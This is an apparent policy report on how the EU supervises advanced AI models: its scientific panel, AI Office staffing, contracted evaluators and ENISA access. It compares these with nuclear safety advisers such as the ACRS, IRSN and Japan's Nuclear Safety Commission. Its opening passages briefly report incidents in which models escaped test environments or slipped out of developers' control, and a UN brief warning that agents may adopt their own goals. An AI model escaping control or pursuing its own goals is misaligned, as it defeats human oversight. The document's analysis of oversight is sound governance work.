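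On 9 October 2026 the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel. According to the Commission, the agenda covered incidents in which people lost control of models, "monitorability" and recursive self-improvement. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, which can then do the same. In her speech, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

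Accounts differ on how much the panel shaped the information requests. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office sent them on the experts' advice. But according to Constantin, Virkkunen told the panel in her opening remarks on 9 October that the first requests had already gone to providers of the most advanced models. The European Commission says that since that meeting the panel has contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office most likely began without the panel and used its questions in a later round.

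Suggesting questions is useful because a badly worded one lets a company give a true answer that reveals nothing, but it is a much more informal contribution than the regulation provides for. There is no public sign that a rapporteur collected 20 authorisations or that the panel asked for the companies' documents in its own right. The regulation gives a rapporteur and contributors a way to access documents that the Commission obtained at the panel's request, but no similar right to answers that the AI Office obtained through its own requests. The Office might share those answers anyway, but the experts who suggested the questions cannot require it to.

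The investigation has also raised doubts about whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it does not, because the Act exempts research. A Commission official told journalists that the rules would not apply during testing, but would apply once a model escaped the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official thought had happened with Hugging Face. This broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico. If the lawyers are right, the panel could identify a real danger in an unreleased model, but the Commission would have no power to act on it.

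The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs, has already published its view of the Hugging Face incident. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on 21 September, 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting. The brief found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and raised the concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals. The UN panel can publish more freely because it has no regulator to protect or investigation to prejudice. Still, its brief shows that experts could say something substantial about the incident in public within about two months.

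No qualified alert or published opinion from the EU panel has come to light. The Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, shows neither, and the Commission's account of the panel's meeting on 23 November mentions no alert. An alert could still exist, since the Commission may not have to publish one.

The lack of a known alert is only weak evidence that the members are timid. OpenAI and Anthropic had already told the Commission about their incidents, so an alert would have given the AI Office little new information, and the Office was already using the powers an alert is meant to trigger. A harder test would be a risk that the AI Office had missed, or preferred not to pursue because the provider was European or the Commission was in a trade dispute.

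The panel's ordinary work has hardly begun. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, almost six months after the Commission announced its members. The AI Office explained where it wanted scientific help and invited members to propose topics to discuss with it. Members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission reported no finished advice from the meeting.

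There also appear to be no published rules of procedure. The secretariat must publish them without undue delay, so their absence from the panel's page in early November may mean that the members had not yet adopted any. The rules should settle how the panel votes, including whether it can treat a member's silence as agreement. Until they exist, a member proposing an alert knows that it needs 31 votes but not exactly how those votes will be counted.

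## Does any AI regulator have its own technical support organisation?

No AI regulator has a technical support organisation (TSO) like those that nuclear regulators use. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a company's model for testing, but it has few people to do the tests. The United Kingdom and the United States have public institutes that test advanced models, but neither country has a regulator that licenses those models, so nobody has to act on what the institutes find.

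### The AI Office's own staff

The AI Office has between 125 and 140 employees. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists more than 125, including lawyers, economists and administrative assistants, in six units. Judging by their names, most of these units promote AI in fields such as robotics and health. The US Atomic Energy Commission also combined promotion with regulation, until Congress broke it up in the 1970s.

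Testing falls mainly to the AI Safety unit. Before the office's enforcement powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A report at the end of July put the number at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By either count, the unit is about half the size of Bel V, Belgium's small TSO. The AI Office's specialists presumably also have to read companies' safety reports and draft information requests, in addition to running tests.

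Recruitment has been slow. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI institute, but had not yet found a head for the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. That was apparently in 2025, and the office has grown since, but outsiders still think it is too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the safety unit's present staff.

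Besides extra staff, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office political backing and "operational independence" (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). More engineers would help the office find a dangerous capability, but they would still report within the Commission, which has to weigh the finding against trade with the United States.

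### What the contractors do

The AI Office has hired outside organisations to supply some of the skills it lacks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, its tender was worth €9.08 million and was divided into six separate contracts. Five cover risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI. The sixth covers software and computing infrastructure for testing AI agents.

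The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for each of the five risks. The contractor and the AI Office first hold workshops to describe how the harm could happen and to set thresholds for concern. The contractor then adapts existing public tests and develops new ones that are "private to the Commission". It also writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk, briefs the office regularly on new developments, and carries out more complex evaluations when the office asks.

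Private tests matter because a company can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on public test questions. The model may then do well on the test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or it may learn to refuse those questions while still answering similar ones.

The complex evaluations include uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. In a hypothetical study, researchers ask 100 volunteers to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires the same skills as a dangerous one. All of them can use the internet, but only half can also use the model. If five people succeed without the model and 15 succeed with it, the model has tripled the success rate. A study like this costs much more than a set of automated questions, but it comes closer to measuring what a regulator needs to know.

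Three groups of contractors have announced that they won lots. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a three-year project that includes assessments of the most advanced models. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* covers the contract on cyberattacks. The Technopolis Group announced that its work on sociotechnical risks would run until the end of 2028.

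| Risk | Lead contractor | Others involved |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation | SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp |
| Cyberattacks | Capgemini, a consultancy | Wavestone, a consultancy; LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, a consultancy | TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |

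FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the lot for harmful manipulation, where it will try to make models behave badly.

These organisations give the AI Office skills that it could not have recruited quickly, but the budget is small. The six lots share €9.08 million over three years, or about €3 million a year. That is less than a twentieth of what France's IRSN spent on supporting its regulator in 2022. An average lot gets about €500,000 a year, which might pay for four or five experienced researchers before any laboratory or computing costs.

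The contracts are also temporary, unlike a TSO. When they end, the Commission should still have its private tests, but the people who know why a test works and when it gives a misleading result may have moved to other clients. A new model can make a test obsolete within months, so the office will need people who can rebuild its tests as well as run them.

Some contractors may work for both the regulator and the companies it regulates. Capgemini helps businesses adopt AI, so it may have commercial relationships with providers whose models it is asked to assess. The contracts may well deal with such conflicts, but the published summary of the tender doesn't mention independence from AI companies. Using the same contractors as other governments also creates a milder form of the nuclear profession's problem with shared methods. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological threat evaluations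 from the US government's AI institute (SecureBio, 2026). This should save the EU work, but if SecureBio has overlooked a route to a biological weapon, both governments may overlook it too.

### Independent experts under Article 92

The AI Office can carry out a formal evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act if a company's documents leave doubt about whether it complies with the law, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to do the evaluation on its behalf. All of them must meet the same legal criteria for expertise and independence.

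Panel members come closest to a TSO's work when the Commission appoints them to evaluate a model, because they can run their own tests on it. But a member who does this may also be working on the same model for the panel. Suppose a cybersecurity specialist is the panel's rapporteur on whether a model has systemic risk, and the Commission then appoints her to test whether that model can break into computer networks. She finds that it can't. If a colleague later argues that her test was too easy, she will have to judge a criticism of her own work.

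Under Article 7(4) of the implementing regulation, the Commission must consider whether the evaluation could harm the expert's independence, impartiality or objectivity in any panel task she already has. If the Commission concludes that it could, it must give that task to another member. She remains on the panel and carries on with the evaluation.

This rule is sensible, but it covers only tasks that the expert already has when the Commission appoints her. It also doesn't bar her from voting on a qualified alert about the model she tested, although the panel's rules of procedure could. An ACRS member could not normally vote on work he or she had done outside the committee.

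The rule could also be misused. The Commission alone decides whether there is a conflict, and when there is one, the panel loses the expert. Officials could therefore offer an interesting evaluation to a rapporteur whose panel task was causing trouble, then relieve her of that task. There is no sign that anyone has done this, and she could presumably decline the offer. Letting the panel's chair object to the reassignment would make this kind of misuse harder.

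By late November 2026 the Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluation. The Commission's AI Office sent its first written information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked providers about security, the monitoring of models after release, and independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission could carry out an Article 92 evaluation next.

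### Who else tests models for the EU?

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has permanent scientists and its own computers, looks most like a technical support organisation inside a regulator. In October 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it was comparing the abilities, limits and risks of American, European and Chinese models, according to *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), LB.ua's Ukrainian summary of Politico's reporting.

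The Chinese models have open weights, which means anyone can download and run them. The centre ran them on its own secure infrastructure without negotiating special access, so the developers could not delay the tests and presumably had no right to read the results before publication. Such testing is as free from company influence as possible, but it can only be done after the developers have released the weights, when it is too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading.

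The most capable closed models are harder to get access to. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch (TecnoAndroid, *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA*). It had to wait until September 2026 for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). TecnoAndroid put the delay at five months, while Euronews put it at three (*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). The two outlets may have counted from different releases, since Anthropic had announced an earlier Mythos model in April.

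Anthropic was not solely responsible for the delay. The New Indian Express connects it to US export control orders and quotes an anonymous EU official who admitted that the same problem could recur. Nuclear regulators in Europe rarely face a similar problem. No foreign government can keep French inspectors out of a reactor in France, for example. The EU's legal power to demand access to a model is less useful if a company would have to break American law to comply.

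ENISA's tests also serve a different purpose from a TSO's. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a secure platform that ENISA and the Joint Research Centre were to set up by the end of 2026. Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to test whether a model helps them defend their systems. A power company, for example, might test how well a model finds flaws in a copy of its control software. Participants arrange their own access to the models, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their test methods. The Commission says the platform isn't meant for checking compliance with the AI Act.

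The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them in September but gave no details.

The Commission has also planned testing facilities for AI products, as distinct from the underlying models. In 2024 it called for proposals to develop test procedures and training material for future Union Testing Facilities, which would help national authorities check products already on the market. The facilities would also give independent technical advice when the AI Board or a national authority asked for it. As planned, they would be quite close to a TSO for the national regulators of AI products. The AI Office would still need separate support for its work on the most capable models.

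### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the nearest equivalents to nuclear TSOs in staff and testing ability. They employ researchers who develop tests and run them on advanced models, sometimes before release. The UK institute is part of the British government's science and technology department, and CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for measurement standards. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and took their present names in 2025.

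AI institutes also buy in expertise. In *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (Find a Tender, 2025), the British government announced an outside partner for research and evaluations on cyberattacks and autonomous AI. A six-month contract with RAND Europe, worth £348,959, covers ways to identify and monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2026). The UK institute also commissioned an outside review of its risk assessment methods for about £64,000, according to another notice on Find a Tender. Such contracts are less worrying when they supplement a strong technical staff than when they replace one, because the staff can judge the contractor's work.

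A study that the UK institute published in May 2026 shows what such a staff can add. The institute examined how well the most advanced models performed in controlled cybersecurity tests without human help. It found that the length of task the models could complete, usually measured as the time a skilled person would need, was doubling in months rather than years, and that the pace might be increasing. If the length doubled every four months, for example, and the best models could manage one-hour tasks in January, the best models the following January could manage eight-hour tasks.

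A single company would struggle to provide this evidence because its tests may change from one model to the next, and its results may not be comparable with a competitor's. A public institute can apply the same tests to several companies' models over a long period. The Commission cited the British finding in its cybersecurity action plan, so the EU partly relied on another country's institute to explain why the problem was urgent.

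The Commission did not describe the terms on which the institute got its models, or say whether the companies could read the text before publication. Both affect how much a reader should trust a test. A company has a legitimate reason to check a draft for instructions that would help an attacker. But if it can also dispute the conclusions, or delay publication until after the model's launch, the published report may be milder than the findings.

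The institutes' access to unreleased models depends largely on voluntary agreements with the companies. The US institute announced such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. A company can offer less time, withhold a version of the model, or decline to renew the agreement. It would lose some public credibility by doing so, which gives a government institute more bargaining power than a small non-profit has. Still, an institute that publishes a harsh report on a company's model depends on the same company for access to its next one.

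No licence depends on the institutes' findings either. The NRC must wait for the ACRS's report before it licenses a new power reactor, but no agency in either country has to consider an institute's report before a company releases a model, or reply to it afterwards. If testers found that an unreleased model could shut down a power grid, they could warn the company and brief ministers, and might persuade both, but the company could still lawfully release the model unless some other law applied.

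The EU's arrangements are nearly the reverse. The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but much of its testing capacity is still only contracted or planned. A British-style institute attached to the AI Office would come close to a nuclear technical support organisation.

### Evaluators whom the companies choose

In the meantime, the EU relies partly on evaluators whom the companies engage. Providers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to have qualified, independent outsiders carry out some evaluations. The providers must send the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators with their own report on the model.

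When a company hires an outside evaluator, the office gains expertise it doesn't have to pay for, and a respected evaluator has a reputation to protect. But the company normally decides whom to hire, when the work starts and which version of the model to provide. An evaluator who gets the model five days before launch may truthfully report that it found no serious danger in that time, and asking for five weeks could lose it the job to a less demanding evaluator.

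The European Commission wants these evaluators to be free from the provider's financial influence, which is hard to reconcile with a fee that the provider negotiates and pays. Belgian and French nuclear operators helped to fund their countries' TSOs but could not choose a more lenient one. The AI Office could similarly collect a fee from each provider of a model with systemic risk and choose the evaluator itself, so that providers could not reward a lenient report with another contract.

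Such a system would need enough evaluators to choose from. According to the Commission's action plan, most leading organisations that test models for companies before release are based outside the EU. If there are only three good evaluators of biological risks and all already work for the main companies, assigning them centrally won't make them much more independent.

### Has anyone proposed a nuclear-style body for AI?

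There are few proposals, and none found so far describes in detail an AI body modelled on the ACRS or a nuclear TSO. Current proposals for the EU concern access and testing capacity and are not based on nuclear advisory bodies.

According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The AI Office has shown interest in something similar. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The closest nuclear precedent is the NRC's resident inspectors, who work full-time at power plants. An embedded team could see failed tests and internal arguments that never reach a formal report. It could also grow too close to the company's staff, which is why the NRC limits how long an inspector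 may stay at one plant.

Martino Lena considers access necessary but not sufficient. Companies also decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. A TSO could use it to see where its judgment differed from a company's, but not to determine which choice was right.

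The Commission has the official plan that comes closest to a TSO. In its action plan, it promises a call for organisations to set up an "EU evaluation capacity" in 2027. This would test models independently, check whether companies' safety measures work, and give early warning of new risks. It must cover cybersecurity and could also cover biology. It would build on expertise in the member states, and might in time give the AI Office the permanent technical support that its present contracts don't provide.

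However, the Commission wants the same organisation to serve the companies. It would be a "European choice" for providers that need an outside evaluator under the Code of Practice, and its work would also support the AI Office's enforcement. A company could hire it to test a model and send the report to the AI Office, which might then ask the same organisation whether the test was good enough. The IAEA warns nuclear TSOs against doing the same analysis for both the regulator and the company. The Commission has not yet published the call, so it could still require separate teams or reserve the organisation for the AI Office.

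## Has nuclear safety advice been candid, and has it changed decisions?

Nuclear safety experts have often told regulators unwelcome things, though more freely in private than in public. Their advice has changed individual reactors more easily than policy. Experts are candid if they tell the regulator or the industry something it doesn't want to hear, and influential if someone changes a design, a rule or a decision as a result. These need separate evidence. The ACRS was candid about the Michigan reactor in 1956 but had little influence, while a committee that asks for very little can have all its advice accepted for that reason.

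### Safer designs for individual reactors

The ACRS had its clearest successes when it objected to something specific about a planned reactor. In 1958 the city of Piqua, Ohio, wanted a small reactor at its municipal power plant, cooled by an organic liquid instead of water. That August, after hearing only a talk by the AEC's staff, the ACRS told the AEC's chairman that it tentatively considered the site unsuitable.

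The committee gave its reasons that November in *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1958). The reactor would stand in an urban area with no empty zone around it, and neither the local weather nor water would safely disperse escaped radioactive material. The organic liquid could also catch fire. The designers planned to boil xylene, a flammable solvent, to remove the heat that the core would still give off after shutdown, which made the fire hazard worse.

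By then the city and the reactor's designer, Atomics International, had already proposed better containment and a new site about a quarter of a mile from the nearest populated area. In May 1959 the ACRS wrote that it still disliked putting power reactors next to populated areas, but that it could accept this site if the containment leaked very little and the rest of the design was adequate. In July it expected the project to meet the containment conditions, and in 1961, when it considered the proposal to operate the plant, it described the containment as adequate.

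The committee was candid in rejecting the city's chosen site outright. It evidently had influence too, since the applicant offered to move the reactor three weeks after the committee discussed it. But the AEC's staff had reported on the hazards before then, so their report may also have influenced the applicant.

Bowen and colleagues list Piqua among the committee's notable achievements, along with two cases from the mid-1960s. In 1964 the ACRS raised a concern about the Connecticut Yankee plant's control rods, which absorb neutrons to limit the chain reaction. The water in this type of reactor is under very high pressure. If the metal housing around a rod's drive mechanism broke, the pressure could shoot the rod out of the core in a fraction of a second, causing a power surge in that part of the core that might damage the fuel. The committee's concern led to changes in the design of large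 water-cooled reactors.

In 1966 the committee observed that nobody had paid enough attention to emergency planning, and the regulator eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans. The advice was probably awkward for companies, because planning to evacuate the neighbours meant admitting to them that other safety measures could fail.

NuScale Power's small modular reactor is a more recent example. Its cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons. In some accidents the water would boil, leaving most of the boron behind, and the steam would condense into water containing very little boron. If enough of it flowed into the core, the chain reaction might restart after the reactor had shut down. The ACRS discussed NuScale at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020 and wrote 27 related reports. In 2020 it concluded that the design was safe enough to build, but it identified several issues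 that might add significantly to the risk and asked to review them again.

In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, with 77 megawatts per module instead of 50. It had changed the design to address the ACRS's concerns, including boron dilution, and the committee recommended approval in May 2025. The committee had raised those concerns gently, as reservations attached to a favourable opinion, but they still led to design changes. It helped that NuScale already had a reason to submit a new design, because it wanted to sell a bigger reactor.

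Bowen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the committee's effect on safety, so they cannot show how often it succeeds. In each case, the applicant could satisfy the committee by changing a design or a site, and the AEC or NRC did not have to admit it had been wrong about reactors in general.

### The 1965 letter on pressure vessels

In 1965 and 1966 the committee questioned assumptions behind every large reactor in the country. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes what followed. Walker was the NRC's historian and the agency sponsored the book, but its conclusions are unflattering to the AEC. He writes that the NRC gave him full access to its records and left the conclusions to him.

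A reactor's core sits in a pressure vessel, a steel container with walls three to ten inches thick in the plants of that time. Engineers considered it incredible that a vessel would burst, so they did not design plants to cope with it. A burst vessel could lose the water that cooled the core, and its lid or bolts might fly off and pierce the containment building.

Several ACRS members were no longer sure that the failure of a reactor vessel could be ruled out. Vessels in other industries had a good safety record partly because their owners regularly inspected them and repaired flaws, but nobody was doing this for nuclear vessels. Scientists had only recently begun to study how radiation changed the properties of metals. Larger reactors also needed vessels with thicker walls, which manufacturers had less experience making.

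The question became urgent when Commonwealth Edison applied to build a second reactor at Dresden, about forty miles from Chicago. At 715 megawatts, it would be much larger than any reactor the AEC had licensed. David Okrent, a nuclear physicist on the committee, pressed the company and General Electric, the reactor's builder, about what would happen if the vessel ruptured. A General Electric representative suggested that the containment could withstand a partial break but not a complete one.

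The committee approved the reactor because the site was fairly remote. In a separate letter to the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, on 24 November 1965, it asked for better inspection of vessels during manufacture and operation. It also wanted designs that would protect the containment from flying debris, keep the core cool after a rupture, and trap most of the radioactive material even if the containment failed. The ACRS accompanied these requests with reassurance, saying that it saw no undue hazard to the public and describing the new design features as "desirable, even prudent" for many future reactors.

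Even this annoyed the AEC, which for the first time attached its own statement when it published a committee letter. It said its research programme was already dealing with such matters and it would go on judging reactor safety case by case. The industry was openly hostile. One unnamed representative complained that companies always had to prove things, while committee members could "just think, opine". A spokesman for Babcock & Wilcox, which made reactor vessels, said the possibility of a massive failure was now zero.

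The committee nevertheless got much of what it wanted on manufacture and inspection. The AEC's staff told companies to design plants so that inspectors could look for cracks. In August 1967 the staff also published detailed criteria for building and testing vessels, which went beyond the engineering profession's own code. Manufacturers said some of the criteria were impossible to meet with current technology, but the profession later adopted several. By July 1968 the committee was satisfied that vessels had become substantially more reliable.

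It made much less progress on designing reactors to survive a burst vessel. The committee wrote in another draft letter that more was necessary for sites near large populations, but never sent it, for reasons Walker could not find. Okrent made the same point in comments attached to the committee's report on the Zion plants in Illinois.

The committee was candid in public, though cautious. The AEC acted on the requests that companies could meet by making and checking the same vessel more carefully, but surviving a rupture would have required a different plant. The committee thought the AEC could limit extra protection to plants near cities, but the AEC's staff insisted that any new requirement apply everywhere, which made the advice more expensive to follow than the committee intended.

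### The 1966 letter that the committee withheld

The next dispute was about what would happen if a reactor core melted. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to replace the water quickly. If that system fails too, the fuel can melt through the reactor vessel and then the concrete floor, which engineers called the "China syndrome". Molten fuel can also cause an explosion if it meets water.

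Experts had been confident that the containment around the older, smaller reactors would hold even if the core melted. But reactors had grown faster than their containment buildings, which left less room for rising heat and pressure. In the summer of 1966 the committee was reviewing a third reactor at Dresden and a second at Indian Point, north of New York City. The new Indian Point reactor would be three times as large as the existing one. When members asked how these plants would deal with a molten core, neither the utilities nor the manufacturers had a satisfactory answer.

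General Electric agreed to add another emergency cooling system at Dresden. Westinghouse, which was designing the Indian Point reactor, planned two independent systems and a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel, though it did not regard the catcher as a proven safeguard. The committee agreed to approve both plants and to send Seaborg a strongly worded letter at the same time. By mid-August it had a draft that called for more reliable emergency cooling and ways to withstand a molten core if the cooling failed, both to be well developed within two years.

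The AEC had complained that it received no warning of the 1965 letter, so this time the committee showed the draft to Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee not to send it. They and their staff worried that the public might misunderstand the letter, and some people already opposed the Indian Point reactor. Seaborg also feared that the letter could harm the industry. He proposed that a task force study the problem first.

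Some committee members protested that they had approved the two reactors on the understanding that the letter would go out. But the committee gave way because it thought the task force was a good idea and hoped the AEC had already understood its point from the draft. It also worried that a hasty letter would support industry critics who called it capricious or hostile to reactors.

A month later the ACRS sent a milder letter, *Report on Reactor Safety Research Program* (1966). It listed thirteen research topics, starting with molten fuel and emergency cooling and also including leak detection and radioactive waste in the Great Lakes. The committee asked for a "vigorous research program" on molten fuel, and for the industry to study designs that could cope if emergency cooling failed. But it did not repeat the two-year goal or mention Dresden or Indian Point. It ended by saying that the research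 would help the AEC review new reactors faster. A reader could easily have missed that the committee doubted whether the containment of the newest reactors would hold.

The committee had been frank with the AEC, and this had some effect. Both new plants got better emergency cooling. At Okrent's suggestion, the AEC's staff also told the owners of older plants to make checking their emergency cooling a top priority. Some of these plants had almost none. The public learned less than the commissioners did, because the 1957 law made the committee's reports public but did not cover a letter that the committee had agreed not to send.

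The task force took a year instead of the planned two months. Its chairman, William Ergen, was a former ACRS member. Of the other eleven members, six came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutions that the AEC funded. Ergen warned the committee that this mix might make the report too optimistic. He and a minority of the members considered writing a dissent because many of the report's conclusions rested on judgment rather than established fact, but they dropped the idea after the others agreed to revisions.

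The report, published in October 1967, was the first official public acknowledgement that a core meltdown could breach a reactor's containment, though it also expressed confidence in existing emergency cooling. The AEC gave no hint of the findings in its press release and withdrew the report's catalogue number, which made the report harder to obtain. In February 1968 the ACRS told Seaborg it was disappointed that the report contained so little about new designs.

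The AEC redirected its main safety experiment, a test reactor in Idaho, towards finding out whether emergency cooling worked. But by early 1970 it did not expect the decisive tests before late 1974. Annual spending on safety research for ordinary water-cooled reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, partly because the AEC gave priority to breeder reactors. The division that ran the research ignored requests to study designs that could survive a molten core. Meanwhile, the AEC continued to license the construction of new plants.

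Walker attributes much of the disagreement between the committee and the staff to their different jobs. The committee issued no licences, so it could ask whatever it liked. The staff had to decide on applications within a reasonable time while utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers, and their agency also had to promote nuclear power. They also thought keeping reactors away from cities was the better protection, so they saw less need for designs that would make urban reactors safe. The staff may have been right about where to put reactors, but that does not explain why the public could not read the committee's view.

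In October 1966, part of the core melted in the Michigan reactor that the committee had doubted ten years earlier. Two pieces of zirconium, which the designers had added to limit the damage from molten fuel, had come loose and blocked the flow of coolant to two of the 103 fuel assemblies. The accident did not seriously threaten the public, and nobody on the committee had predicted this fault. But an accident caused by a safety feature illustrates why the committee had worried about how little anyone knew.

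### The warnings before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators believed the system contained too much water, because their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. They cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

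Carlyle Michelson had described the underlying problem in 1977. He was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government-owned utility, and a consultant to the ACRS. Reactor safety work at the time focused on the sudden rupture of the largest pipe. Michelson instead studied very small leaks in reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox, which also built the Three Mile Island reactor. He found that the pressuriser could look full while the core was running short of water, so operators could not rely on the pressuriser's water level.

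Michelson gave his draft to Jesse Ebersole, an ACRS member who had also worked at the Tennessee Valley Authority. Ebersole raised the problem in the committee's review of Pebble Springs, a plant proposed for Oregon. In January 1978 an internal NRC memo warned that a misleading level reading might cause operators to turn off emergency cooling too soon. The NRC did not pass this warning on to operating plants, and the Tennessee Valley Authority's separate approach to Babcock & Wilcox did not lead to a warning to operators either. John Kemeny's presidential commission on the accident traced these and other missed warnings.

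Michelson and Ebersole were candid and had identified a danger that most of their profession had overlooked. But Ebersole raised it as a question about a plant that had not yet been built, and the committee apparently never wrote to the commissioners to say that existing plants needed a warning. A question in a licence review goes to the applicant, who has to answer it only for its own reactor. The operators of reactors that the committee had already reviewed needed the information most.

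The NRC acted quickly after the accident. According to its *Task II.K*, it issued nine bulletins to operating plants between 1 April and 26 July 1979. It also set out to improve emergency procedures and operator training for small leaks. It could presumably have sent operators a short notice about the pressuriser a year earlier, at almost no cost. The warning reached several people who could have acted on it, and nobody seems to have suppressed it, but none of them was clearly responsible for telling the control rooms.

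### IRSN and the Flamanville welds

In 2019, France's IRSN publicly disagreed with EDF, a powerful state-controlled utility, over the new reactor EDF was building at Flamanville in Normandy. Eight welds where the main steam pipes pass through the containment's double wall did not meet the required quality. EDF had designed the plant assuming that these pipes would never break and had left out the usual protection against a break, so the welds had to be exceptionally good.

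The welds were very hard to reach, so EDF hoped to show that they were safe enough to leave in place. In April 2019 IRSN advised EDF to repair them, and the regulator's permanent group of experts took a similar view. EDF then asked whether it could postpone the repairs until about 2024, after the reactor had started. In June the regulator, ASN, told EDF to repair the welds before starting the reactor. EDF later estimated that this would add €1.5 billion to the cost of a project that was already years late.

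EDF plainly did not welcome IRSN's advice, but the decision still matched it. IRSN's influence on the decision is less clear, because ASN's own staff and its permanent group also criticized the welds. IRSN disagreed with the operator but not with the regulator, so the case is better evidence that IRSN was independent of EDF than that ASN would accept advice it disliked.

### Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission

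Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, an official body of experts, apparently let the industry help write its advice. The commission set guidelines for nuclear plants and checked the work of the ministries that regulated them. In its 1990 design guideline, it said that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of all alternating-current power because workers could be expected to repair the power lines or emergency generators in time.

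A working group of the commission looked at the question again in the early 1990s, when other countries were tightening their rules. According to Japanese press reports from June 2012, based on documents the commission had just released, the working group asked utilities to draft reasons why planning for a longer power failure was unnecessary. The guideline did not change. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and cut off its power for days, and three reactor cores melted.

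In February 2012, the commission's chairman, Haruki Madarame, admitted to the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident that the guidelines had been flawed. He said Japan had put its effort into explaining why it did not need to do what other countries were doing. In its report that July, the inquiry called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Madarame's testimony closely matches the press reports. The finding of collusion is also consistent with them, but does not by itself prove that the commission made this particular request.

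The commission had influence, because utilities could cite its guideline when they decided what to leave out. But it had no view of its own on a question that would cost the utilities money. An advisory body in this position can be worse than none, since a utility's excuse carries more weight when independent experts present it as their official opinion. Without the documents released in 2012, the guideline would look like an honest technical mistake.

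### What the acceptance figures can show

The ACRS publishes figures that seem to measure its influence. Bowen and colleagues report that the NRC had fully implemented, or would fully implement, about 85% of the committee's recommendations from fiscal 2023, and would at least partly implement the rest.

The committee itself produced the figure, which includes promises as well as completed work. A request to clarify a paragraph also counts as much as a request to redesign a cooling system. A high acceptance rate could mean that the NRC respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for what the NRC is willing to do.

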